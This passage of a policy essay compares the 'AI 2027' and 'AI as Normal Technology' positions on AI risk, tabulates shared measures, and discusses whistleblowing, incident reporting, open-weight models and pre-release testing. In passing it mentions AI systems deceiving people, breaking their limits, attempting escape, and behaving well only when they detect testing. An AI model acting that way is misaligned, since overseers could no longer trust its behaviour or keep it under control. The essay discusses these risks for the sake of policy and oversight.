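Finally, people may be unable to correct their failings well enough or in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The Hugging Face attack supports part of each position. Better communication inside OpenAI might have prevented it, because a team had seen warning signs in May. But OpenAI had every reason to be careful and still did not act on those signs in time, so it would be unwise to rely on carefulness alone.

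### What both sides support, and where they conflict

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 article in Asterisk by Kapoor, Narayanan and three members of the *AI 2027* team, sets out policies that all five support. They expect AI systems to go on having faults that tests miss, so they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned. They agree that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also want governments to watch for any rapid, secret improvement in AI, although only the three from *AI 2027* think an intelligence explosion is likely.

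Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls outside the model to keep AI manageable, but *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as systems become superhuman, which would make solving alignment essential.

| Measure | Against takeover | Against societal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows when agents break their limits | Shows patterns of fraud, bias and accidents |
| Independent audits | Can find dangerous abilities before release | Can find bias and privacy faults |
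| Protecting models from theft | Keeps them from reckless developers | Keeps them from criminals |
| Research on hidden goals | Essential if systems may deceive people | Little effect |
| Bias tests for hiring software | Little effect | Protects applicants now |
| Bans on open-weight models | Fewer people can alter a dangerous model | A few companies gain power |
| Joint slowdown by leading companies | More time for safety research | More time to adapt, but later benefits and weaker competition |

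The effects of even the shared measures depend on their details. An auditor who looks only for the dangers listed in the White House accord, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, could approve a model that discriminates against job applicants. The editorial in The Korea Times calls for companies to report incidents in confidence, while the joint article calls for the information to reach the public. Software researchers often keep a flaw secret until it is fixed and then publish it, and a regulator could do the same with incident reports.

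Protection for whistleblowers is one of the easier measures to agree on. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to punish staff who raised concerns. The dangers they listed included deeper inequality, misinformation, and a loss of control that could end in extinction. The same law can easily protect an engineer who reports that a model tried to escape or that it discriminates.

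Open-weight models are the hardest case because they let small firms compete with large ones and independent researchers study a system without the developer's permission, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to encourage open models cautiously and to be ready to change course. But a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so changing course would affect only later releases. A ban might also be hard to undo, because the companies it protected from competition would have the money and the motive to defend it.

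A government could instead test each very capable model before release and block only those that failed, as Amodei proposed in June. Most open models would remain legal. Kapoor and Narayanan would fear that officials would ban models on weaker and weaker grounds, so the law would need published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date. It would also need testers who could recognise a dangerous model, including one that behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.
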